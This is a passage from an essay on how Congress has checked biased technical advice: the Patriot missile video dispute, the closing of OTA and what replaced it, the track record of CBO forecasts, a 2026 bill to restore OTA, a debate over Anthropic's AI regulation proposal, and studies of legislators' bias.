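An 80 percent success rate implies that each Patriot succeeded about 42 percent of the time, so the tapes should have shown many more hits. Postol put the odds against 25 misses and one hit at more than 60,000 to 1. If the true overall success rate were 40 percent, the odds would be only about 17 to 1. Both figures assume that the tapes were a random sample and that each Patriot's result was independent of the others. If three Patriots all homed in on the same piece of fuel tank, the misses would come in clusters and the odds would be lower.

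Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank who had cooperated with Raytheon, objected to the tapes as evidence. A television camera records 30 frames a second. At the height of a typical interception, a Scud travelled about 2 kilometres a second, or nearly 70 metres between frames. By the time a frame showed the Patriot exploding, the Scud would have travelled farther, so a perfect interception would look like a late one.

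In October 1992 GAO took the same side in *Postol's Video Analysis*, a letter to Frank Horton, the senior Republican on Conyers's committee. It concluded that nobody could rely on the tapes to determine how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. GAO took its reasons from experts in universities, industry and government and did no technical review of the tapes itself. This was much weaker than its work on the spreadsheet, for which the auditors had gone back to the original records. The letter also reports that Postol and the Defense Department generally agreed with its findings. Postol's agreement is hard to reconcile with the long defence of the tapes that he and his MIT colleague George Lewis published the next year.

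Lewis and Postol agreed that the tapes could not measure a near miss, so they looked for large misses. They measured distance in steps, where one step was how far the Scud moved between frames. If the explosion first appeared at least three steps from the Scud, they called it a clear miss. The Scud might have moved by up to one step since the explosion, so the explosion had occurred at least two steps away, or about 130 metres when the Scud was filmed from the side. No fragment could have done damage at that range. They classed 24 of 32 attempts as clear misses. In the other eight, the glare of the explosion covered the Scud, and they followed whatever emerged from the glare. In several of these cases, an object kept falling fast and there was a flash on the ground.

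In 1993 the American Physical Society appointed a panel to examine the dispute. Its members, Sullivan and colleagues, came from universities, the government and the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. They did not measure the tapes again and could not vouch for every figure, but they reviewed the method in detail and found most of the technical criticisms either wrong or irrelevant. They called the Army's study dismissing the tapes "cursory at best" and said it had relied mainly on edited newscasts. They also disagreed with Lewis and Postol on one point, doubting that friction with the air could explain why the falling Scuds glowed so brightly.

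The panel's members then made a comparison that anyone could follow. With later additions, Lewis and Postol had scored 29 engagements, finding 28 failures and one Scud that might have fallen outside the defended area. The Army admitted to only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. Both scores could not be right, even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement that the tapes missed. The panel's members next threw out every case without a flash or extensive damage on the ground. That left 19 failures, still one more than the Army's total, even if all 25 other engagements were successes. A difference of one proves nothing by itself, because the Army had scored a few Scuds as diverted, and one of these could have exploded and been scored as a failure from the tapes. But for the Army's figure to be right, nearly every engagement outside the tapes had to have been a success.

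The evidence from the tapes is weakest in its reliance on the flashes, because if they were burning fuel rather than exploding warheads, many of the failures become uncertain. The panel's members thought this unlikely, because the fuel tanks would have fallen much more slowly than the objects on the tapes. One member, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, had reservations about whether the brightest object was always the warhead, but he supported the overall conclusions about the tapes. On the public evidence, Patriot very likely performed far worse than the Army claimed, but nobody can give an exact success rate.

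### The committee's report

In September 1992 The Christian Science Monitor reported that Conyers's staff would probably issue a report within a week, finding evidence of few hits, if any. The House Committee on Government Operations instead published its findings as ten pages in a general account of its activities in 1991 and 1992. It wrote that definitive statements by the administration and Raytheon had misled Congress and the public, and that the Army's revised study had many of the same faults as the first.

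It did not accuse the Army of lying about the early scores. It said that Bush, General Norman Schwarzkopf and many others had probably not known that their claims were false, and blamed the confusion of war, misleading symbols on the screens and the lack of proper searches in Saudi Arabia. This explains the figures of February 1991 well enough, but is less convincing for those of a year later, when the analysts had time to check a telephone log and instead treated an absence of reported damage as proof of a kill. People who expected Patriot to work could have done this sincerely, and bias seems the most likely explanation.

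The panel's members concluded that the office that bought a weapon and the company that made it should not be the only ones to study its performance after a war. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to combine the tapes with the Army's secret data in a joint study, which might have settled the matter. The Defense Department replied two months later that another independent review would add little.

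The Army accepted that it needed better records. Brigadier General John Urias said in Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003) that it built data recorders into Patriot after 1991. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Army announced that Patriot had stopped all nine missiles it engaged, but some of the recorders had not been running.

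## Why the Office of Technology Assessment closed and what Congress uses now

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, three years after two of its other agencies examined the Patriot claims. OTA's appropriation for fiscal 1995, $21.3 million, was its largest, although its budget had peaked in 1992 after adjusting for inflation. The law capped its staff at 143, but OTA reported nearly 200 people in 1994, perhaps because it had begun to count contractors. These figures come from a history of the office by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which credits OTA with about 750 assessments, background papers and other products. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close, and its money ran out in February 1996.

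Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and wanted a smaller government. The new House never formally appointed its six members to the Office of Technology Assessment's board, so those seats were empty when the House debated whether to keep the office. Ron Packard, the California Republican whose subcommittee handled Congress's own budget, called the closure "legislative rightsizing".

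Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to CRS. His colleague Henry Hyde told the House that this would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million without losing the function. It is unclear whether the House passed Houghton's amendment. The CRS history states that it did not, but also quotes a 1995 Senate committee report that says the House had adopted an amendment transferring OTA's functions to CRS. The Senate committee was probably right, since it was explaining why it opposed the transfer. It thought the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would substantially harm CRS. Congress ultimately funded only OTA's closure.

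### Why Congress chose OTA

Some Republicans thought OTA was biased, but that doesn't explain the closure very well. Critics complained about its work on missile defence, and the journalist Donald Lambro had written in 1980 that its studies always agreed with Senator Edward Kennedy. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* called the belief that OTA was biased the main reason Republicans opposed reviving it. But Packard praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" and argued that other agencies could do the same work, while Houghton and Hyde tried to keep the work going. Packard may have been polite about an office he distrusted, but if bias was his main reason, it's odd that he didn't raise it.

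The complaint that OTA was slow was better founded. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Committee on Science, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said a report could take 18 months or more because it covered so much and went through outside review. But OTA also gave briefings and testimony and wrote short memos, so committees did not always have to wait for the full report. The House committee that wanted to close OTA suggested universities and the National Academy of Sciences as alternatives, and neither was known for working quickly. Slowness probably lost OTA some support, but it doesn't explain why Congress thought the alternatives were better.

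Packard's own explanation was that OTA duplicated work that staff at CRS and GAO could already do. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. Later events mostly support Inouye. In 2001 Congress told GAO to try a technology assessment, and two years later House and Senate negotiators reported that the trial had generally shown a need for this kind of work. Committees that had relied on OTA also heard from fewer research witnesses after it closed, which suggests that nobody had been duplicating everything it did. Packard may well have believed in 1995 that CRS and GAO could replace it.

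The savings alone cannot have mattered much either. OTA's $22 million was roughly 0.0015 percent of 1995 federal spending, which was about $1.5 trillion. Houghton's plan would have saved a third of OTA's budget and kept most of the analysts. But if Packard's party mainly wanted to show voters that it could abolish an agency, that plan would have defeated the purpose. The desire for a symbolic cut could therefore plausibly explain why Congress closed an agency, but not why it chose OTA.

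The Federation of American Scientists, which supports a new office, argues that too few members of Congress had ever used OTA. It cites research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to what the decision-maker needs at the time. They also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually harm the others. The Federation thinks OTA's advice was credible and legitimate but never salient.

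OTA's rules on who could request a study help explain this. A new member with a question about nuclear waste could call CRS, but had no right to an OTA study. The Federation doesn't say how many members used OTA, so its argument rests partly on OTA's closure, which has other possible explanations.

The survival of other agencies also supports this argument. CRS answers questions from every member. Closing the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, would have disrupted the budget process. GAO audits programmes across the government, often at the request of committees that want evidence of waste. OTA's evenly split board and its refusal to recommend policies had kept either party from seeing it as an enemy, but had not given many members a reason to defend it. Most likely, the new majority wanted to close an agency and chose OTA because the fewest members would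 miss it.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final spending law did not include the money.

### What took over the work

After OTA closed, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but its use of the Academies soon returned to the earlier level, according to an analysis that CRS cites. The Academies usually convene diverse experts to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress wanted a trustworthy account of their options rather than to be told what to do. OTA did not ask its advisers to agree, whereas a panel that has to agree may also leave out the disagreements that a legislator most needs to see.

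GAO began with a trial. In 2001 House and Senate negotiators set aside up to $500,000 for one technology assessment and asked for the results by June 15, 2002. Three senators chose border-control technologies as the subject, and GAO narrowed it to biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. GAO used its normal audit procedures and had the National Academies convene two meetings, where 35 outside experts gave advice. It published the report in November 2002, about five months late but still faster than OTA had completed many of its assessments.

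GAO's assessment programme stayed small for years. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for an assessment centre. The same year, Senate appropriators told GAO to take on only assessments of national importance that leaders of both chambers supported. An OTA study had needed only the support of one committee chair and the board. The stricter rule would have made it hard to examine a weapon or reactor that either chamber's leaders favoured, and an independent opinion is most useful in those cases.

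Between 2002 and April 2020, GAO published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019, at Congress's urging, it set up a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It started with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to 100 to 140 if Congress wanted enough work from it. The team also audits federal science programmes and gives committees technical help. As of 2020, no law specifically authorised GAO's assessments, and Congress had guided them mainly through reports attached to spending bills.

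The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, reviewed all these arrangements in 2019. It found that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings by 63 percent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Members' offices were devoting more of their effort to messages from constituents. Better studies are of limited use if nobody in Congress has time to read them, so the Academy wanted to strengthen both the agencies and Congress's capacity to use them.

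It recommended that GAO develop its new team and adapt its procedures to technology assessment, and that CRS give more quick answers and consultations. It also proposed a congressional science adviser, who would help committees recruit technical staff and look for problems Congress would face later. A council would keep the agencies from repeating each other's work.

The Academy did not consider whether to reopen OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told Congress that this did not mean the panel thought reopening it was a terrible idea. But Congress had declined to do so for 25 years, and he doubted that a new office would keep enough support. This was a judgment about politics, not about which office would give better advice. Congress had ordered CRS to commission the review, although CRS was one of the agencies being reviewed. Nothing suggests that this influenced the result.

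Of the three sources Congress can use to check an agency or contractor, CRS is the quickest but has the weakest powers. The Academies can recruit leading specialists, and Congress does not control their annual budget as it does its own agencies' budgets, but they depend on sponsors to commission studies. GAO now has a growing technical staff as well as its auditors, so it could in principle examine both a weapon's design and the evidence that the weapon works, work that OTA and GAO used to do separately.

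GAO's funding is not secure, however. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by nearly half, from about $812 million to about $415 million, while GAO was investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had approved. The Senate did not agree, and the spending law that Congress passed that November kept the budget at about $812 million. Unlike OTA in 1995, GAO had enough support to keep its funding.

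### Advice that Congress can score

Unlike OTA, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can build a track record, because anyone can compare its budget and economic forecasts with the actual results within a year or two. Legislators can use that record to judge a forecaster without understanding the model behind the forecasts.

Each winter CBO reports how accurate its projections for the latest fiscal year were. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections*, his testimony as CBO's director, Swagel (2024) explained that the agency first removes the effects of laws passed after the projections were made. This is fair because CBO has to assume that current laws will continue. If Congress cuts taxes after the forecast, the lost revenue does not show that the forecast was bad.

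The latest report, by CBO (2026), covers fiscal 2025. These are the errors in its projections of June 2024, about four months before that year began:

| | Actual amount ($ billion) | Error in projection | Average size of past errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 5,235 | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | 7,016 | 2% too low | 3% |
| Deficit | 1,782 | too high by 0.7% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) underestimated revenue by $334 billion and spending by $121 billion. These errors partly offset each other, so the deficit was only about $214 billion smaller than projected.

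CBO also gives a second set of figures that excludes customs duties, which rose sharply after President Donald Trump raised tariffs in 2025. By those figures, it underestimated revenue by 4 percent and overestimated the deficit by 0.3 percent of GDP. An agency that evaluates its own forecasts can choose adjustments that make them look more accurate, and excluding customs duties has that effect here. But CBO published both sets, so readers can decide whether it should have foreseen the tariffs.

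The direction of CBO's errors, as well as their size, can help show whether its forecasts are biased. CBO underestimated fiscal 2024 spending by 6 percent and the deficit by 1.1 percent of GDP (CBO 2025). In 2025 it overestimated the deficit. Two years are too few to rule out bias, but a forecaster who wanted to make deficits look small would not usually overestimate them. Anyone can extend this test as CBO publishes more results.

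Critics use the same figures. RealClearMarkets (2026) ran an article arguing that members should be very skeptical of CBO because its forecasts are "almost always wrong", citing its 25 percent underestimate of corporate tax receipts in fiscal 2022. That is a large error, and members should know about it. But any forecast that gives an exact number will almost always be wrong, so a member deciding whom to believe needs to know whether other forecasters make smaller errors.

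CBO publishes that comparison too. Its forecasting record, updated in July 2025 (CBO 2025), goes back as far as 1976 and compares its economic forecasts with the administration's and with two surveys of private forecasters. The administration also compares its economic assumptions with those of CBO, the Federal Reserve and private forecasters, in the economic chapter published with the 2027 budget (White House 2026).

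They currently disagree about growth. According to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*, by a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, CBO expected growth of about 1.8 percent a year after 2026. The administration's budget office expected about 3 percent over the next few years. The gap grows quickly. After five years at each rate, the economy would have grown by:

1.018⁵ − 1 ≈ 9.3 percent, or 1.03⁵ − 1 ≈ 15.9 percent

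A higher growth forecast implies more tax revenue, which makes a president's tax cuts and spending plans look more affordable, so the administration has a reason to prefer it. The higher forecast could still be right, and by the early 2030s members of Congress will be able to see which forecast was closer.

Legislators can also check a forecaster's stated confidence against outcomes. In early 2026, CBO gave a two-thirds chance that unemployment that year would be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent, and the same chance that inflation would be between 1.7 and 3.7 percent (CBO 2026). One outcome is too little evidence to judge such a range, but over 30 separate forecasts, about 20 outcomes should fall inside their ranges. If only 10 did, CBO would be overstating its certainty, as the 1975 reactor study did.

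### What a track record cannot cover

Nobody could have scored the reactor study in the same way. It estimated one core melt every 200 years among 100 reactors, so even if it was right, the first melt might not have come within a lifetime. Budget forecasts are easy to score because the same agency makes the same kind of forecast every year and the Treasury soon publishes the actual figures. An estimate of whether a new missile defence would survive a nuclear attack isn't repeated every year, and there is no prompt result to compare it with.

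Much of the Congressional Budget Office's work is hard to check for accuracy. If the office estimates that a bill would cost $10 billion and Congress rejects the bill, there is no outcome to compare with the estimate. If Congress passes it, the Treasury can report what the government spent but not what it would have spent without the bill. Warnings are hard to check for a similar reason. If an expert warns that a dam will fail and the state repairs it, the dam's survival makes the warning look mistaken, even though the expert may have been right.

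An adviser who forecasts one kind of thing well may be less reliable on another. One who is careful about this year's tax receipts, which people will check, may be less careful about a tax cut's effects in 2050, which they probably won't. A forecasting record also can't determine whether Congress should accept a larger deficit to pay for something it values.

New technologies don't fit these conditions well. Their developers may have forecast progress often but have no record of forecasting the risk that worries Congress most. Members would need someone to examine the reasoning and evidence behind a claim about that risk.

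### The bill to create a new office

On October 29, 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to restore OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Three other Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, sponsored it with him, as did Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses, and Congress had about two months to pass this one before the session ended.

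Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, describes the bill's main provisions. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and report on emerging technologies of national importance. It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplication. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. The bill does not specify a budget, but the most recent request for such an office was $6 million. OTA's last full budget was worth $33.4 million in 2019 dollars.

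The sponsors gave their reasons in a press release from Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Takano said Congress could not keep "flying blind into the future". Casten was confident that he could evaluate energy technologies but not cybersecurity or genetic engineering, and he wondered how many valuable technologies Congress had failed to fund in favour of less useful ones. Obernolte said better advice would help Congress deal with complex problems without unnecessarily hindering innovation. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *I Want My OTA* (2026) that members should not have to rely solely on a salesman to understand a technology's risks and rewards.

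Packard's argument about duplication is stronger now than it was in 1995, because GAO has a technology team that Congress built because OTA closed. A supporter of GAO could reasonably argue that the $6 million should go to that team instead. McCord's doubt also remains, since only one of the five sponsors is a Republican and a new office would need support from both parties for many years.

The two-week deadline is an obvious response to complaints that OTA was slow and that few members used it, and it might attract many more requests. But no office can assemble a panel of opponents and supporters, commission analysis and send a draft to dozens of reviewers in two weeks. A quick answer would depend on what a few staff members already knew, much as a CRS answer does. The office could answer most questions quickly and do full assessments of a few, but on $6 million a year, the quick answers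 might leave little time for the assessments.

Staff on leave from industry would bring current knowledge that is hard to get otherwise. But they would have a conflict of interest if they assessed their employer's products and expected to return to that employer within a year. The office could reduce this problem by keeping them off those assessments and naming everyone who contributed to each answer.

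### An AI company advises Congress on AI rules

One month after Takano introduced the bill, Congress received the kind of advice such an office might examine. On November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can help build its successors, and control over the general pace of development.

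VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block the training or release of a model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's established companies get the government to write rules in their favour. He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large laboratories could absorb but start-ups could not. Advocates of AI safety have long replied that small models are risky too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

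Anthropic has a stake in the rules. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of the measures that Amodei wanted to make compulsory. A company that already follows a rule spends less than its rivals to comply when the rule becomes law, so Anthropic would have this advantage even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

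Anthropic's overall interest is harder to determine. A compulsory wait could hurt the leading company most, because it has the strongest model to use. It could also protect that company's lead if the rules made it harder for others to catch up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, and the company had recently delayed training its next model, but both claims come from Anthropic itself.

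Support from other companies does not settle the matter either. On the same day, OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it has little reason to support rules designed to favour Anthropic alone, but both might still gain from rules that favoured large companies over small ones. Sacks also has interests in the matter. He is a venture capitalist by profession, and he says the rules would harm start-ups. He also works for an administration that generally prefers lighter regulation.

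All this gives a member reason to check both men's claims, but it doesn't show which are true. Some are easier to check than others. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that it would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. GAO or CRS could estimate how many companies had passed that threshold and how many were likely to pass it within five years. CBO already estimates what many bills would cost private companies, so it could check whether the expense would fall mainly on small companies. If so, Congress could raise the threshold or exempt small companies without having to judge Anthropic's motives.

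Amodei's claim that AI development needs to slow down is much harder to check because it depends on how likely a company is to lose control of a model it has not yet built. Nobody has a track record of estimating that. The National Academies or GAO's technology team could bring in experts who disagree, list the assumptions on each side, and identify which ones the companies' existing tests support, but they could not give Congress a reliable probability.

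They would also need evidence held by the companies. The executive branch has an office for AI standards, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish it in law. That office could give Congress useful technical advice, but it answers to the administration, whose adviser is on one side of this dispute. GAO's right to see records applies mainly to federal agencies and recipients of federal money. To get a company's internal test results, a committee would normally have to rely on voluntary cooperation or issue a subpoena. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies could produce better evidence, provided the companies did not choose the evaluators and the law let Congress read what they found.

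## Which checks exposed biased advice and which did not

Congress has rarely had nearly as much access as evaluators inside an AI company would have, but laypeople have still caught several misleading claims. The table compares the main attempts to check expert advice.

| Case and check | Evidence examined | What came to light | Time taken | Before the decision? | Left unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
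| Safeguard, 1969–70: opposed witnesses, follow-up questions | Whom officials had consulted, when, and what a panel had concluded | Officials had overstated scientists' support | Two days to about a month per claim | Partly: the earliest exchanges preceded the 1969 vote | How many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack |
| Safeguard, 1969–71: professional society's inquiry | Testimony and cited sources, mainly the opponents' | Real errors by critics, mixed with petty ones | 22 months | No | Whether Safeguard would protect Minuteman |
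| Minnesota power line, 1977–78: science court | None, because the court never sat | Nothing | About a year of negotiation | No: construction began first | Health effects and the need for the line |
| Reactor safety, 1977–78: outside review | The study's method, calculations and summary | A misleading summary and understated uncertainty | About 18 months | No: Congress had extended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975 | The chance of a core melt |
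| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984–88: technology assessment | Officials' plans and the assumptions behind them | Total protection appeared out of reach | 18 months for the 1985 study | Yes, before any deployment | Whether the software would work |
| Cold fusion, 1989: federal hearing and review | Other laboratories' attempts at replication | Many found no heat or radiation | Under four months from the announcement | Yes | Why a few laboratories reported heat |
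| Cold fusion, 1989: Utah's funding condition | Reports of excess heat | Nothing that stopped the money | About three months | Yes, but the council released the money | Whether fusion had produced the heat |
| Patriot, 1992: evidence audit | The Army's records of each engagement | The records supported few of the claimed kills | About three months to the first findings | No: Congress had heard the claims a year earlier | The true success rate |
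| Budget forecasts, every year: track record | Forecasts and actual results | The size and direction of past errors | A few months after each fiscal year | Too late for that year's votes, in time for later ones | What the government would have spent without a given law |

### Records and assumptions

Laypeople did best when they asked what evidence the advice rested on. Fulbright's questions about whom Packard had consulted and GAO's check of the Patriot spreadsheet established facts that both sides had to accept.

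Laypeople did worst when the experts disagreed about an assumption, such as what the Soviet Union would build by 1975, because questioning in Washington could not reveal the answer.

Citizens who deliberate about technical policy seem to ask similar questions. Rountree (2021) describes "verifiability" emerging as their standard and finds both harms and benefits in it. One obvious danger is that people will dismiss a warning about the future because nobody can verify it yet.

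The Strategic Defense Initiative fits the pattern less well, because OTA mainly examined assumptions and did so well. But OTA had specialists on its staff and panel, and although it identified the assumptions, it could not say which would prove true. The reactor study is also a mixed case, because a careful staff member could have noticed the missing cancer deaths but probably not the faulty control rod calculation.

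Asking about the evidence behind expert advice is not enough to expose bias. An audit can mislead if it examines mostly one side, as the Operations Research Society's inquiry did, and a requirement to replicate results can fail if the standard for success is too loose, as Utah's was.

Laypeople's better results with records also partly reflect what anyone can check afterwards. We can check whether Fulbright got the right answer about Packard's consultations. Some senators may have judged well how many Minuteman missiles would have survived, but nobody can check that judgment.

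### What the successful checks had in common

Most of the successful checks relied on competent people whom the adviser did not control. Panofsky, Drell and Goldberger could contradict the Pentagon without losing their jobs, and national laboratories could test cold fusion without the University of Utah's permission. Utah's council had no independent experts of its own. Formal independence seems to have mattered less than including critics, since the NRC helped to choose the members of the reactor review and still received a severe report.

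Access to documents mattered nearly as much. The O'Neill report settled what the panel had concluded, and the Patriot audits would have been impossible without the Army's data books. Laboratories with their own palladium and heavy water, however, could attempt replication without Utah's files, though better experimental details would have helped.

Public proceedings allowed people to correct statements about themselves. If Foster had described the O'Neill panel's advice in a private briefing, Drell and Goldberger might never have known to contradict him.

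Finally, in each case a legislator wanted to check the advice. Fulbright doubted the Safeguard missile defense system, Udall distrusted the summary of the reactor safety study, and Conyers was a Democrat examining a Republican administration's claims.

Party rivalry can motivate scrutiny, but unevenly. Ban and colleagues found that House committees called relatively fewer executive officials to testify under divided government when the subject was one of the president's priorities. On subjects the president rarely mentioned, divided government made little difference. An obscure programme may therefore escape scrutiny even when the opposing party controls the committee.

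People who have a reason to investigate also have a reason to find something wrong, and the White House was delighted with an inquiry that criticised its opponents. The best protection against this bias was to ask a question whose answer could embarrass the person asking it. Fulbright took that risk when he asked Laird for the scientists' names, because they could have come and endorsed Safeguard as the president had described it.

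Nobody can tell from these cases which condition mattered most. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only nine rows. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a determined chairman is likely to hold public hearings, demand documents and look for outside experts.

### The cases nobody heard about

These cases are well documented because somebody publicly disputed the advice. If an adviser misled a committee and nobody noticed, there was no hearing and probably no written account of it.

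The cases can show how legislators caught misleading advice but not how often they caught it, because a historian who searches for exposed claims misses those that were never caught. Suppose legislators caught ten misleading technical claims over some period. The historian would find the same ten whether legislators had heard 20 such claims, a detection rate of 50 percent, or 1,000, a rate of 1 percent.

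The Safeguard case shows that even a good check can miss evidence. When senators exposed Foster's account of the O'Neill panel, they did not have Bell Laboratories' more damaging warning about the system, which Spinardi described decades later. Researchers have not searched private papers to a comparable extent for most of the other cases, so the advisers in those cases may look more candid than they were.

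False alarms are hard to count too. A committee that wrongly discredited a sound claim might have ended the project that would have proved the adviser right, and one that examined a sound claim and found nothing wrong would attract little attention. The cases are also mostly about weapons and energy in one country, so they are a weak guide to how a parliament would handle advice on drugs or banking.

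### Findings that changed little

Exposing biased advice often failed to change the decision. The Senate let Safeguard continue despite the embarrassing exchanges of 1969, and the Strategic Defense Initiative continued after OTA's 1985 report, though with less ambitious goals.

The checks had more effect on what advisers said and recorded than on decisions. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the reactor summary, and the Army lowered its Patriot figures and set out to keep better records. The next committee will have better evidence as a result, but these changes did not reverse any decisions. Congress's decision matched the evidence most clearly on cold fusion, where it only had to withhold money.

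A vote to approve a program doesn't prove that legislators ignored the evidence. A senator could conclude that Packard had been evasive and still think the Soviet threat justified Safeguard. It is hard to know how many senators would have changed their minds if the evidence had been stronger.

### Did lawmakers want to know?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments run with the help of a national association of municipalities in Brazil. In one, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and gave up an average of about $36 worth to learn what a study had found about early childhood programmes. They gave up more for studies with larger samples, as a statistician would advise, and moved their estimates towards the results, though about a quarter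 didn't change their estimates at all. There was little sign that officials favoured results that suited their earlier beliefs, but the test was not very precise.

The other experiment measured what mayors did. It covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 percent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. If the invitation affected only those who came, the gain across everyone invited was:

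0.379 × 10 ≈ 4 percentage points

That is a respectable effect for one short talk. But the letters were cheap, and mayors could send them without abandoning a political position. The session may also have worked partly by reminding mayors that the letters existed.

Danish city councillors interpreted evidence less accurately when the subject divided their parties. In late 2014, 954 of them answered a survey containing invented figures on public services, such as how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. The councillors had to convert the numbers into percentages to see that 84 percent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 percent with the other. When the schools or other suppliers had neutral labels, such as A and B, about three-quarters of councillors picked the better one.

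Other councillors saw the same figures with the suppliers labelled public and private. Depending on the version, an estimated 84 to 98 percent of those whose views on privatisation most favoured the correct answer got it right, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views most opposed it. In a further test where the private supplier did best, increasing the evidence from one set of figures to five widened the gap from 28 to 50 percentage points, because the extra figures mostly helped councillors who already liked the answer.

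The councillors were making quick judgments about fictional suppliers, and wrong answers had no consequences. Some may have been stating a preference rather than misreading the table. Still, the task required only an understanding of percentages, far less technical knowledge than a senator needed to judge a missile defence.

Many of the same survey's respondents also compared two suppliers of care for the elderly. Some had to justify their answer to an imagined person who disagreed. This should have encouraged care, and in a separate test councillors who had to justify themselves did spend about a fifth longer reading the evidence. But it made their bias worse:

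| Councillors' task | Correct when the answer was least welcome (%) | Correct when it was most welcome (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the better supplier | 57 | 92 |
| Choose and justify the choice | 44 | 98 |

The effect came from councillors with at least five years in office. Ordinary Danes seemed to become less biased when they had to justify their answers, though the evidence for that was weaker. Experienced politicians may have learned to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their side. If so, a public hearing lets outside experts correct a witness but has the drawback of making members defend their positions in front of opponents.

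*Flexible Estimation of Policy Preferences for Witnesses in Committee Hearings* (Esterling and Park, 2024) examines a random sample of 29 congressional hearings, held between 2000 and 2003, on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. For each of 669 pairs of member and witness, it counts what the member said to the witness, separating sentences that evidence could prove wrong from opinions and anecdotes. Most members asked most witnesses nothing. When members did make a checkable point or ask a checkable question, they tended to direct it to witnesses whose policy views were closer to their own.

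Esterling and Park interpret this as a search for useful information. A member may well learn more from an expert with similar priorities, but exposing a biased claim usually means questioning the person who made it, as Fulbright did. The finding also depends on how witnesses' views are measured. Esterling and Park infer those views partly from the questioning itself, and the pattern disappeared when they put members and witnesses on a single left–right scale. They leave open whether members changed their minds or were reading questions that staff had prepared.

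In *Buying Expertise*, Esterling (2007) found that members of Congress with more capacity for policy analysis took a greater part in analytical discussion at Medicare hearings and attracted more money from interest groups. Esterling argues that these contributions reward members for developing this capacity. That may be true, but the finding could also mean that the members best equipped to question an interested adviser often have financial ties to the adviser's side.

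Committees also tend to cite different research depending on which party controls them. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents. Of the scientific papers that committees had cited at least twice, 31 percent had been cited under both parties, compared with about 59 percent expected if party control had made no difference. The difference in sources remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were also nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-controlled committees.

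Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found more overlap between the parties' citations on public finance and health costs than on the environment or inequality. A citation does not show that a member read the paper, and many of the citing documents contain witnesses' own statements, so the differences partly reflect whom the majority invited. They still matter for detecting bias, because a committee that hears only one part of the research is less likely to notice what its witness has left out.

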